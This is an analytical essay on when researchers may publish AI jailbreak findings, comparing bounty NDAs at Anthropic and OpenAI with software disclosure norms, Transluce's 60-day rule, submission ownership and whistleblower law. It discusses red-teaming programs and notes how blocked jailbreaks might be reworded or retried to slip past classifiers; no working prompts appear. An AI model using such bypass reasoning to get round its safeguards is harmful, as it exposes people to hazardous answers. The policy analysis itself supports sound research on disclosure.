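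CSO also argued that safe harbor helps enforce the silence. A researcher who breaks a program's rules may lose both the payment and the company's promise not to sue. In the survey that Simpson cites, 60% of researchers said that the risk of being sued or prosecuted might put them off cooperating with a vendor.

In TechTarget's *Hackers vs. lawyers* (2021), Moussouris accused companies of inviting a researcher into a private program with no other participants. The researcher signs the NDA believing that others are competing to report the same flaw, and the company can then leave the report unaddressed. She said she had seen people almost brag about the technique, but she gave no figures for how common it was.

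In the same article, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, offered a partial defence. He wanted companies to agree internally on what researchers could publish before opening a program, since the published terms become "your social contract". He also advised companies with no experience of outside reports to start small. Moussouris agreed that companies should not rush into a public bounty before they can handle the reports. This is a good argument for limiting who takes part and for a period of privacy while a company learns, but not for keeping a repaired flaw secret permanently.

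HackerOne's rules suggest another defence, that nobody has to join a private program. A researcher who reads and accepts the terms can fairly be expected to keep to them. Leitschuh was in a stronger position than most because he had already found the flaws when Zoom offered its terms, so he could turn down the money and publish. Researchers who sign before testing, as those in the jailbreak bounties do, no longer have that choice. As binreaper points out, a researcher also can't withdraw a submission to publish independently.

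Bug bounty programs can pay researchers and still allow publication. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, runs a paid bounty on HackerOne, and its *HackerOne Process* tells staff to disclose issues after a patch, with a 90-day wait. According to binreaper, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which acquires flaws from researchers, gives vendors 120 days to address a flaw and refuses to keep it secret just because the vendor would rather not address it.

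Other programs restrict disclosure much as the AI companies do. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, requires researchers to get its consent before discussing its program or any vulnerabilities, "even resolved items" (*Vulnerability Disclosure Program*). It also asks for at least 60 days to fix a reported issue but does not promise that researchers may publish afterwards. Anthropic's biology bounty has a very similar rule, including the phrase "even resolved ones", so the rule may have come from wording common in software programs rather than from an assessment of biological risk.

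Software practice varies, so the published terms of the jailbreak programs look fairly ordinary next to a private bounty on HackerOne or Bugcrowd but restrictive next to coordinated disclosure. "The software norm" should mean coordinated disclosure, which gives the vendor time to make repairs and eventually lets the researcher publish.

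## When a jailbreak finding may be published

Anthropic and OpenAI both receive reports of flaws from outsiders and report flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic has three rules for the reports it receives and one for the reports it sends. Transluce has one rule for the flaws it finds in AI systems. The table compares these five rules with OpenAI's nearest equivalents. OpenAI does not appear to have a counterpart to Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks.

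| Finding | Who decides | When silence ends | If the company never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological jailbreak, Anthropic's private program | Anthropic | When Anthropic consents, even after a fix | Silence continues |
| Security flaw, Anthropic's public bounty | Anthropic, which asks to coordinate the timing | When Anthropic confirms in writing | No stated deadline, so silence continues |
| Cyber jailbreak in Fable 5, Anthropic's open channel | Anthropic and the researcher | When they agree on the timing | Unclear |
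| Flaw that Claude finds in others' software | Anthropic | When a patch comes out, or after 30 or 45 days (90 for reports before 2027) | Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline |
| Serious flaw that Transluce finds in a public AI system | Transluce | Generally within 60 days of notice | Transluce can publish anyway |
| Biological jailbreak, OpenAI's private program | OpenAI | No published end date | Silence continues |
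| Security flaw reported to OpenAI | OpenAI and the researcher | After a fix or mitigation, on an agreed timeline | No stated deadline |
| Flaw that OpenAI finds in others' software | OpenAI, usually with the vendor's consent | When the vendor consents or an exception applies | OpenAI may publish |

### Flaws reported to Anthropic and OpenAI

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may publish their findings only with Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic sets no deadline for answering a request. HackerOne has a 180-day fallback that allows publication when a request is ignored, but a program's own policy overrides it, so an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal. OpenAI's participants are probably in the same position, since OpenAI has told applicants about an NDA but has not mentioned any end to it.

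The public security bounty appears much less restrictive. In its policy of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only that you coordinate the timing". But it also asks them not to tell anyone that a flaw exists until they have "written confirmation". Anthropic does not explain whether this means confirmation that publication may go ahead or only that the flaw is real, which is how it uses the word elsewhere in the policy. The first reading is more likely, because the second would let a researcher publish a flaw that Anthropic had verified but not yet repaired.

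Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its "best efforts" to keep the researcher updated, but it sets no date for a fix or for permission to publish. A researcher who hears nothing after the acknowledgement is left waiting on the company, much like a participant in the private program. She has more freedom in one respect, because Anthropic's wording is a request and she has signed no NDA. But its safe harbor covers only people who follow the policy, so she could lose that protection if she publishes without an answer.

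She could set a deadline herself, as Project Zero does, but this might also put the safe harbor at risk. Anthropic requires reports to be "unconditional" and free of threats, and a company that disliked a deadline could call it a condition. Anthropic's older policy, from February 2025, suggests that simply announcing a date would be acceptable, because it asks people to include any publication plans in their reports. In that policy, Anthropic also promises to work "expeditiously" with them towards timely disclosure, a promise missing from the 2026 bounty policy.

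Neither policy gives people a way to publish jailbreaks, because Anthropic excludes them from both and asks people to email them instead. The exception is its cyber channel, which requires no NDA and allows coordinated publication. Anthropic announced the channel in a single sentence after the government ban on Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave give the fullest account of its terms. It is unclear whether participants in the biology bounty may ever publish, while in the cyber channel only the publication date is undecided. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no limit on how long Anthropic may take to agree to a date, so a researcher who gets no reply may also be unable to publish.

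OpenAI keeps reports of security flaws in its own products confidential until there is a solution or "sufficient mitigation", and then works out a disclosure timeline with the reporter. This helps researchers when OpenAI fixes the flaw they reported, but not when it rejects their report or never addresses it.

Companies may have a legal reason not to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They offer no evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason, and disorganization would explain many unanswered emails just as well. Even Gleave's FAR.AI, which has contacts at many developers, has had mixed results. In his experience, companies listen but dispute the severity of a finding, choose their own timetable for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they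 will act.

### Flaws that the companies find elsewhere

Anthropic uses Claude to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software and, where authorized, in closed-source software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, and all others after 45 days. If a patch comes out sooner, it publishes then, but it generally withholds the full technical details for another 30 days so that users have time to install the patch. For flaws reported before 1 January 2027, the deadline is 90 days instead of 30 or 45.

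A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, which can be extended by seven more. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the finding to an outside coordinator, and it still publishes when the time runs out.

Anthropic can depart from these targets for what it considers a compelling security reason, and its record is mixed. About three weeks after Anthropic opened a public dashboard of its findings, the security company VulnCheck reported that ten were past the 90-day deadline and still undisclosed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports may be recent, so the unpatched share is not a failure rate. A deadline does little to help maintainers who have more reports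 than they can handle, and Anthropic says it tries to pace its reports for this reason.

OpenAI has chosen looser terms for the flaws it finds in other companies' products. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timelines, and the company usually waits for the vendor's explicit consent before publishing. But it can publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unresponsive or has not acted diligently, if the two disagree materially about severity or patching, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest. OpenAI also says it generally won't take part in bug bounty programs when it reports a flaw. It gives no reason, but many bounties would require it to give up this freedom to publish.

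Neither company offers the same exceptions to people who report flaws to it. Anthropic states that its timelines do not generally cover outside researchers' reports about its own systems. From January, a volunteer who maintains a free software library will have 30 or 45 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw in it, while Anthropic has no limit when someone reports a flaw in its website. Biological hazards can't explain this difference, because both cases involve ordinary software flaws.

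Anthropic has relaxed a secrecy rule before, in Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to find software flaws. It originally required partners to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began telling them they could share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The change shows that Anthropic can replace its own veto with a standard that partners apply themselves, though it is not a precedent for publishing jailbreaks, because the partners' findings are software flaws.

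### Transluce's 60-day limit

When Transluce finds a serious weakness in a publicly available AI system, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may give no warning to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a record of retaliating against researchers. If it has signed an NDA to get privileged access, that agreement may override these rules.

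The 60 days apply to what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks. Transluce defines security vulnerabilities as clear flaws that could soon cause concrete harm and that have a specific, feasible technical fix. It decides case by case how to handle behavioral flaws, such as a model that flatters or manipulates its users. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the wait, and whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products without much helping malicious actors. Transluce reasons that a developer should get advance notice when it can use the time to reduce harm.

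Transluce also makes an exception for information hazards. It may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specifics that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. This exception has no end date, but it covers the dangerous details and would not normally stop Transluce from reporting that a model's safeguards had failed.

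### What counts as a fix

Software deadlines are based on the assumption that the vendor can repair the flaw. A patch usually changes the code that caused it, and an engineer can rerun the old attack to check that it fails. A jailbreak rarely has a single cause like this, and a developer could call several measures a fix. It could block the reported prompt, though a user might get around that by changing a few words. It could train a classifier on many variations of the prompt so that the whole family fails, or retrain the model to refuse. It could also leave the model unchanged and suspend accounts that use the technique. Anthropic does not say on its bounty page which of these would make a jailbreak "resolved".

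Even a good fix fails some of the time. If Fable 5's new classifier blocked 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and Anthropic might notice the account long before the hundredth attempt. But some risk would remain, and a developer could cite it indefinitely as a reason not to publish.

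Outsiders can test a fix without relying on the developer's word. Transluce may withhold some of its attack strings when it reports a weakness. If the developer has blocked only the examples it saw, the withheld strings will still work. If they fail too, the developer has probably dealt with the broader problem. Bounty participants could similarly test new variations after the company reports a fix, but they could not publish the result without permission.

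Companies and researchers disagree about how long a fix takes. Google has said that solving such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since training a classifier to catch a known technique is a smaller job than making a model that no technique can fool. The Fable 5 case supports the shorter estimate for classifiers. Anthropic put the model back on sale with a new classifier on 1 July, about two weeks after the ban. But that is only one case, in cybersecurity, and Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

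A company that runs its model on its own servers can also update a classifier for all its users at once, while most software vendors have to wait for users to install a patch. This removes much of the reason for the 30-day wait after a software patch, so on this point the case for a long publication delay is weaker for jailbreaks than for ordinary software.

### Weaknesses that outlast a fix

The same technique may work on a model the company releases later, because developers reuse training methods and data, and a new model may come with new classifiers that nobody has tested against the old prompt. The prompt may also be more dangerous on the later model, because a more capable model gives an attacker better answers. OpenAI's private program moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 within weeks, so a finding could easily concern a model that is no longer in scope even though its successor has the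 same weakness.

A jailbreak can also become less dangerous over time. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating. A company that never reviews its decision to keep a finding secret would miss this change.

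A technique may also work on rival models, and their developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers needed a process for telling each other about significant risks, to make current and future models safer. Under its new software policy, when a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. Applying the same rule to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models would mean a longer wait while they all respond, but the finding would still be published.

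The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The developer can release a safer version, but it cannot change the copies people already have, and users can run those copies without classifiers. Waiting 60 or 90 days to publish a jailbreak therefore achieves little, because no fix will reach those copies.

The availability of open-weight models could be an argument for publishing at once or for never publishing. Keeping a jailbreak secret protects less than it seems to, because people with the weights can often retrain the model to stop refusing, without a jailbreak. But retraining takes more skill and computing power than pasting in a prompt. A prompt that a company has blocked on its own model may still work on a downloaded one, so the company's fix is not enough to make the full prompt safe to publish.

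### Separating the prompt from the description

Most of these dangers come from the working prompt and the answers it produces. A researcher could leave both out and still report that a universal jailbreak existed, which model it affected, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond. Press coverage of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gives an idea of such a report. In *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*, Aliyeva reports that the British security-testing company Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July about jailbreaks in two of its models, and wrote again about a week later. Moonshot opened an internal review. The article identifies the models and says their answers included instructions related to biological weapons, but it contains nothing that would help readers repeat the attack.

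Anthropic already makes software findings public before it releases their details. Each finding first appears in a ledger on its dashboard as a date and a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can feasibly work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity and status after reporting it, and names the software and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends.

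A ledger like this would suit jailbreaks, because even a general description of one can help attackers. They would learn little from hearing that a jailbreak used role-play, but a skilled attacker might learn most of what they needed from the name of a new kind of technique. A company could fairly withhold the type of technique for longer than the date, the severity and the fact that the jailbreak was fixed.

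The best argument for a longer delay before publication is that publishing a jailbreak does little for the people it endangers. Someone who reads about an unpatched software flaw can stop using the program, but someone threatened by a biological weapon gains no protection from learning that a stranger's chatbot will help build one. Deadlines are also meant to push the vendor to fix the flaw. If nobody yet knows how to fix it, that pressure achieves nothing, and a fixed deadline releases the details while the jailbreak still works. This argument is very hard to rebut when applied to prompts and harmful answers.

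The argument for a fixed end to confidentiality is that a consent clause lets the company that would be embarrassed decide when the silence ends, and that company loses nothing by delaying. Project Zero adopted deadlines because vendors were slow, and Anthropic evidently accepts this reasoning when it is waiting for someone else to act. Potential victims can't patch anything, but governments, customers and rival developers can act on the news that a safeguard failed, even if they never see the prompt.

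Indefinite confidentiality terms may also make dangerous leaks more likely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on the social network X instead of accepting such terms, and they quote one who found the GPT-5.5 bounty's NDA "a lot to ask". A finding posted there reaches attackers before the developer has time to respond. Nobody has measured how many of these people would have joined a program whose confidentiality terms expired, and some probably just want the attention.

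The arguments for long silence and for a fixed end date are compatible, because the first concerns prompts and answers while the second concerns the fact and general nature of a failure. A program could set a date for disclosing the failure in general terms without releasing the prompts and answers, much as Transluce combines a 60-day limit with an exception for hazardous details. A company that needed more time could ask for it and explain why, as maintainers already have to do when they want an extension from Anthropic.

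## Ownership of submissions and the legal force of the terms

Ownership and confidentiality are legally separate, and bounty terms combine them in different ways. A participant may own the report she wrote about her jailbreak but still need permission to publish the jailbreak.

When a researcher assigns a submission to the company, she transfers ownership and then has little more right to copy it than anyone else. When she licenses it, she remains the owner and gives the company permission to use it. Under a non-exclusive licence, she can still use it herself and license it to others, while an exclusive licence bars her from the uses it covers. If the terms make the submission the company's confidential information, she agrees not to reveal its contents, whoever owns it.

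For jailbreaks, confidentiality matters more than ownership. US copyright protects the wording of a report, and perhaps of a long prompt, but not the facts or the technique. A researcher who assigned ownership of her report without promising secrecy could still explain the jailbreak in new words, whereas an NDA would bar her from doing so even if she kept every right in the report.

### Who owns a submission

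Under the terms on Anthropic's public help page, participants in its biology bounty agree that the company may use, store, share or publish what they submit "indefinitely in furtherance of its safety research, model development, and related purposes". The page does not ask them to transfer ownership of anything. The clause extends to data submitted to Anthropic's products, so it seems to cover everything a participant types into Claude while testing, including failed attempts, as well as the final report. Anthropic takes these rights "without further obligation to Participant", so it apparently need not tell participants, credit them or pay them any more if it trains a classifier on their prompts or describes those prompts in a paper.

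Anthropic's public security bounty gives the company fewer rights to submissions. A researcher grants Anthropic "full rights" to use the data in her report, including by sharing it with third parties, but only to address vulnerabilities. Anthropic also promises to credit her in anything it publishes if she agrees, a promise that does not appear on the biology program's page.

A developer has good reasons to want a permanent licence to submissions. It could hardly remove a participant's prompts from a trained classifier if she changed her mind, and it may need to pass a finding to a government quickly. But these reasons would apply even if she were free to publish, so they can't justify requiring her to keep her work confidential.

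Both bounties run on HackerOne. Under its member terms, HackerOne claims no ownership of what researchers submit (HackerOne, 2026). When a researcher submits a report, she grants one licence to HackerOne and another to the company that receives it, whether or not the company pays her. Both licences are perpetual, irrevocable and non-exclusive. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* adds that researchers own the tools, scripts and research they create, unless a program's policy or separate terms provide otherwise.

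However, the general terms of HackerOne (2024) count the content of submissions as confidential information, which they define as information "about a party". A report on a flaw in Claude is therefore most naturally read as Anthropic's confidential information, even though the researcher wrote it. She could object that the terms restrict people who receive someone else's information, and that she found the flaw herself. The wording leaves room for this argument, but a separate NDA that covers "any jailbreaks" would probably defeat it.

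HackerOne may also use confidential information to train AI models, provided that no unauthorized outsider learns it. This is awkward for a biology bounty, where reports include the answers the developer is trying to keep from spreading. HackerOne's general terms have no exception for hazardous material, though Anthropic may have negotiated one.

Bugcrowd takes far more from researchers by default. Researchers assign Bugcrowd all their "Testing Results", which it defines as information about the vulnerabilities they find. If a researcher can't legally assign a right, she grants Bugcrowd an exclusive and perpetual licence instead. She also authorizes Bugcrowd and the program's sponsors to publicize her results along with her username. But she may not publicize them herself without the program owner's consent, because her submission is the owner's confidential information.

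binreaper argues that a Bugcrowd researcher who challenged the silence in court would be "arguing about someone else's intellectual property". This makes too much of the assignment, because copyright does not cover facts and Bugcrowd's confidentiality clause would bind her anyway. OpenAI does not appear to have published ownership terms for its private biology program.

According to binreaper, researchers on Intigriti keep ownership of their reports, while those on YesWeHack transfer ownership to the company when they are paid and must delete their copies when the program ends.

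| Terms | Who owns the report | What the company may do with it | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | No transfer in the published terms | Use, store, share or publish it indefinitely | When Anthropic consents |
| Anthropic, security bounty | No transfer in the published terms | Use and share it to address vulnerabilities | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
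| HackerOne, default | The finder | Use, adapt and distribute it in connection with HackerOne's services | Depends on the program's settings |
| Bugcrowd, default | Bugcrowd | Publicize it with the finder's username | When the program owner consents |
| YesWeHack, per binreaper | The company, once it pays | Anything an owner may do | No procedure for asking |

Most of these terms let the company publish a finding even when the participant who found it may not. If Anthropic described a participant's jailbreak in a paper, she could probably discuss whatever the paper disclosed, because HackerOne's general terms exempt information that becomes public, unless her NDA is stricter. But she would need Anthropic's permission to say that the paper understated how easily she had found the jailbreak or how long the fix had taken. Anthropic could also publish only the results in which its safeguards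 held. No public evidence suggests that it has done this, but outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

OpenAI ran one contest on much more open terms. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in August 2025 the company launched a red-teaming challenge for its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on Kaggle, a data science competition site, with a $500,000 prize fund. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, links to its Kaggle entry in its press release. Team Unit420, another entrant, reported 43 vulnerabilities in four categories and dedicated its work to the public domain, which it described as "in compliance with" the competition's guidelines. This is one team's reading of the guidelines, and it doesn't establish that every entrant had to publish, or how much.

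The contest shows that OpenAI will pay for findings it does not control. But OpenAI had less to gain from secrecy about a model that people had already downloaded. The contest also covered many kinds of flaw, so it is not a precedent for publishing prompts that draw out answers about biological weapons.

### Penalties for speaking

Platforms can punish a researcher without going to court. If she discloses without approval, HackerOne may make her forfeit any reward, and the rule covers conversations and social media posts as well as articles. The penalty is normally a final warning for a first unauthorized disclosure and a permanent ban for a second. HackerOne treats these penalties as a minimum, and its general terms let it close a researcher's account at any time without notice.

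Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* assigns four penalty points for an unauthorized disclosure, and those points never expire. Five points bring a ban, so a researcher who has published once without authorization could lose her account years later for pestering a company for updates, which adds one point. Threatening to disclose adds three. A banned researcher may ask for a review after a year, but Bugcrowd need not reinstate her.

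A participant can lose more from these penalties than the bounty is worth. Someone who earns a living from many companies' programs on HackerOne could lose access to all of them for speaking about one jailbreak. A developer could also withdraw her free access to the model and close her ordinary account, which would hurt a researcher who studies that model. A participant who has already received her award and does not want to return has little to fear from a platform, so the company would have to rely on the contract.

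In *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, Park and Albert (2024) explain that under US law the injured party can claim damages for breach of contract. Some contracts set the amount, and state law determines whether it is enforceable. Otherwise, a court calculates compensation from the value of the contract. That could be hard for a jailbreak bounty, because the developer would have to show what it lost when outsiders learned that a safeguard had failed.

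HackerOne's general terms rule out claims for lost profits or goodwill, but this may not help a participant whom a developer sues. HackerOne treats the contract between a researcher and a company as solely between those two parties, and a separate NDA can have its own rules on damages.

A developer that learned of a planned publication might prefer to seek a court order blocking it. An order would be more useful than damages before a researcher posted a working prompt, but almost useless afterwards. A researcher who ignored the order would risk further penalties from the court.

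A participant who breaks the NDA might also face a claim under trade secret law, which protects valuable information that the public doesn't know. Park and Albert think such a claim is unlikely against someone who worked without information that the company shared privately. A bounty participant has such information, including the question set and perhaps feedback on unreleased classifiers. Her defense would be stronger if she found the jailbreak on a public model without using any of this, but she would still be responsible for breaking the NDA.

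According to Park and Albert, lawsuits are rare because they cost money, the damages for minor breaches are usually small, and suing a researcher can harm a company's reputation. Companies with mature security teams are also less likely to threaten researchers, because they want to keep receiving reports. But a company may sue at a loss to deter other researchers or to stop an embarrassing story about a weakness.

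Legal threats can burden security researchers even when the legal basis is doubtful and the company never follows through. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers who had helped them, for a study summarized in Lawfare. Researchers named contract law as a source of legal risk far more often than anti-hacking laws, usually because their work might breach a product's terms of service. One lawyer said that companies often dropped a threat as soon as the researcher had a lawyer. The interviews do not show how common any of this is, and a signed NDA would give a company a stronger legal basis than most terms of service.

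### When contract law enforces the silence

In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, technology lawyer Kendra Albert argued that bounty platforms had undone the compromise behind coordinated disclosure. Companies now send people who want to report a flaw to a platform where they must first accept confidentiality terms, some of which never expire. Albert argued that these restrictions are legally enforceable only in some circumstances, so researchers should not assume that every term binds them. Albert also called on companies and platforms to ban agreements that require nondisclosure.

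Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), praised the talk and repeated his 2007 point that responsible disclosure is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". If he is right, a company that is sure a court would enforce its confidentiality terms has less reason to fix flaws quickly.

Park and Albert's guide sets out the general rules, which vary by state. A court first asks whether the researcher agreed to the contract, because someone who never agreed to it can't breach it. Courts are less likely to enforce standard terms that people must take or leave, such as a website's terms of service, especially if the site gave no meaningful notice of them. They usually enforce NDAs, because people sign them deliberately and can, at least in principle, negotiate them. If a company changes its terms, the new version generally binds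 only people whom it has notified.

These rules help some researchers much more than others. Someone who finds a flaw on her own and sees the confidentiality terms only when she looks for somewhere to report it can reasonably argue that she never truly accepted them. A participant in a jailbreak program applies, signs a separate document before seeing the questions, and in return gets access and a chance at a large award. She may have had no real power to negotiate, but courts often enforce standard contracts that people knowingly sign. Albert's argument is therefore weakest for the private programs at Anthropic and OpenAI, though it might still help someone who emailed a jailbreak to either company without joining its program.

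A signed NDA can also fail in part. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which could matter for a phrase as broad as "any other information related to the Program". They can refuse to enforce a promise when the public interest against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a federal appeals court declined to enforce a surveying company's promise of confidentiality to its client because the survey showed that the client's oil well ran under a neighbour's land.

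A participant could make a similar argument if a developer left a dangerous jailbreak unfixed and she revealed only that it existed. But the oil company was wronging its neighbour, while a developer whose safeguard fails may have broken no law. The developer could also argue that secrecy serves the public, since careless talk about a jailbreak might help an attacker. She would have a much better case for publishing a redacted description after a fix than for publishing the prompt itself. No court appears to have ruled on an NDA from a jailbreak bounty.

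### Laws that protect reports to authorities

Some statutes limit NDAs, but they mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. A jailbreak isn't a breach in itself, so a participant would usually have to connect it to one, for instance with evidence that the developer told investors its safeguards were holding when its bounty reports showed they were not.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers any "individual", so a bounty participant should have it whether or not she was paid. It protects her against claims under trade secret law, but the Act does not mention claims for breach of contract. If the developer sued her under the NDA, she would probably have to argue that public policy forbids companies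 from punishing such a report.

The same Act requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. It is unclear whether a bounty participant counts as a contractor. Under HackerOne's member terms, the participant is not HackerOne's employee, contractor or agent, but the terms don't settle the participant's relationship with the developer.

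Securities law may offer her more protection. Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), nobody may impede an individual from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers more than employees, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million to settle SEC charges over agreements with its clients. It also applies to private companies, so it should protect a participant who tells the SEC that a developer misled its investors about safeguards. It would not protect her if she told a health agency or a journalist.

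California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable AI models to use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. These include a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and violations of the Act. A covered employee must be an employee whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so most bounty participants would fall outside the definition. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who did this work.

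SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so a participant might have evidence of a violation to report to the attorney general. The federal immunity would protect her from a trade secret claim, but nothing in SB 53 would release her from the NDA. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a jailbreak that a researcher found in testing and that harmed nobody would not normally qualify.

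HackerOne's code of conduct states that its disclosure rules should not conflict with legally protected reports to "specific agencies". This preserves a researcher's existing rights but adds none. None of the US rules would help a participant who wanted to warn a rival developer or publish a paper after a fix.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group of people. It covers anyone who learns of a breach in a "work-related context", including self-employed people and volunteers, and no agreement can waive its protections. A person who reports properly is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She may also disclose the breach publicly if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public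 interest.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a participant could more plausibly tie a neglected jailbreak to a breach in Europe than in the United States. She would still have to show that the provider had neglected its duties, which a single successful jailbreak would not prove. It also seems untested whether an invited bounty hunter works in a "work-related context", as the directive requires for protection. If she lived in Europe and had signed an NDA under US law with a US company, a court might first have to decide which country's rules applied.

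## Effects on researchers' papers and on independent evaluation

A jailbreak bounty's NDA can affect what researchers publish even if no court ever rules on it. A participant needs permission to publish what she found. If she later studies the same models on her own, she may struggle to prove that her results don't draw on the program. Some researchers who want to publish will not apply, which changes who does the testing.

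### Findings that participants cannot publish

An academic can plan around an embargo with a known end date. Anthropic's published terms give none, so she could not promise a journal or funder that the work would ever appear. The risk is greatest for a doctoral student, who could spend months on a jailbreak and have nothing to put in a thesis.

Participants who win no money still give up the freedom to publish. Users of the discussion site Hacker News objected to this when OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 bounty in April 2026. One pointed out that OpenAI could refuse to pay a participant and still keep her findings secret. Another thought that everyone except the winner would be wasting their time, because they could not publish their results. OpenAI's terms support much of this criticism, since the NDA covered all findings, with no exception for unpaid ones.

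There is little evidence of how many papers these terms have kept from being published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe their own experience and quote online comments, but give no count of withheld papers and mention no participant who published with permission. Withheld papers leave no public trace, and approved papers need not mention the approval. Someone could survey participants, but the NDA might stop them from answering, and Anthropic does not let participants identify one another.

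Some researchers would hold back findings even without an NDA. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws on informal discussions among people who test AI models. It reports that some researchers, lacking clear guidance on what they could release, shared sensitive findings only with close contacts or published them late. An NDA with a fixed end date might help these researchers, since they would know when they could publish.

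### Proving that a later result is independent

If a participant leaves a program and publishes a jailbreak of the same model six months later, the developer could reasonably suspect that she found at least part of it while under contract. Confidentiality agreements often exempt information that the signer developed independently, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an exemption for its biology bounty.

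The closest available wording to the bounty NDAs comes from OpenAI's contracts with the organizations that assess its models before release, excerpted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One excerpt exempts information that the signer "can document" was independently developed, without OpenAI's confidential information, by people who had no access to it. An organization can meet this condition by giving the work to staff who never saw the confidential material, but a researcher working alone can't, because she has seen it herself. If the bounty NDAs contain the same clause, it would be almost useless to an individual participant.

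Other exemptions in the excerpts would help her more. One covers information she had before OpenAI disclosed it to her, so a dated record of the techniques she knew before signing would be useful. She could publish a hash of the record to prove its date without revealing its contents. Another exemption ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI might argue that an unfixed weakness is a trade secret, so this exemption may not help with the findings that matter most.

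It is harder for bounty participants than for pre-release assessors to separate their later work from their confidential work, because they mostly attack models already on sale. An assessor can often show that her later results came from a different version than the one she tested. Anthropic's participants test its public model under a special model name, so the company's records should show which attempts they made for the program, but they can't show where an idea came from. A participant who learned in March that one approach always fails will avoid it in September, and nobody could separate that knowledge from her general skill.

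### A comparison of four developers' safeguards

Suppose an evaluator joins Anthropic's program in March, finds a universal jailbreak and reports it. In September she wants to publish a comparison of the safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. She uses ordinary paid accounts and tries only techniques that others had published before March. The table applies the terms on Anthropic's help page because the contract is not public.

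| Part of her study | Can she report it? | What a reader could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the other three developers | Probably, unless "any jailbreaks" includes jailbreaks of rivals' models | Whether her work for Anthropic guided the tests |
| Results for Claude, using published techniques | She should ask first, because the page has no exception for public techniques | Whether she knows a stronger attack |
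| The March jailbreak, and whether it still works | Only with Anthropic's consent | Whether it exists |
| The fact that she took part in the program | Yes | What she learned there |
| Anthropic's refusal of a request to publish | Only with Anthropic's consent | Whether she asked |

She also needs questions to put to the models. She can't use Anthropic's, and having seen them, she can't easily write her own without either copying them or deliberately avoiding them. She could not prove to a reader that the two sets differ without revealing Anthropic's. A colleague who never joined the program could write the questions for her.

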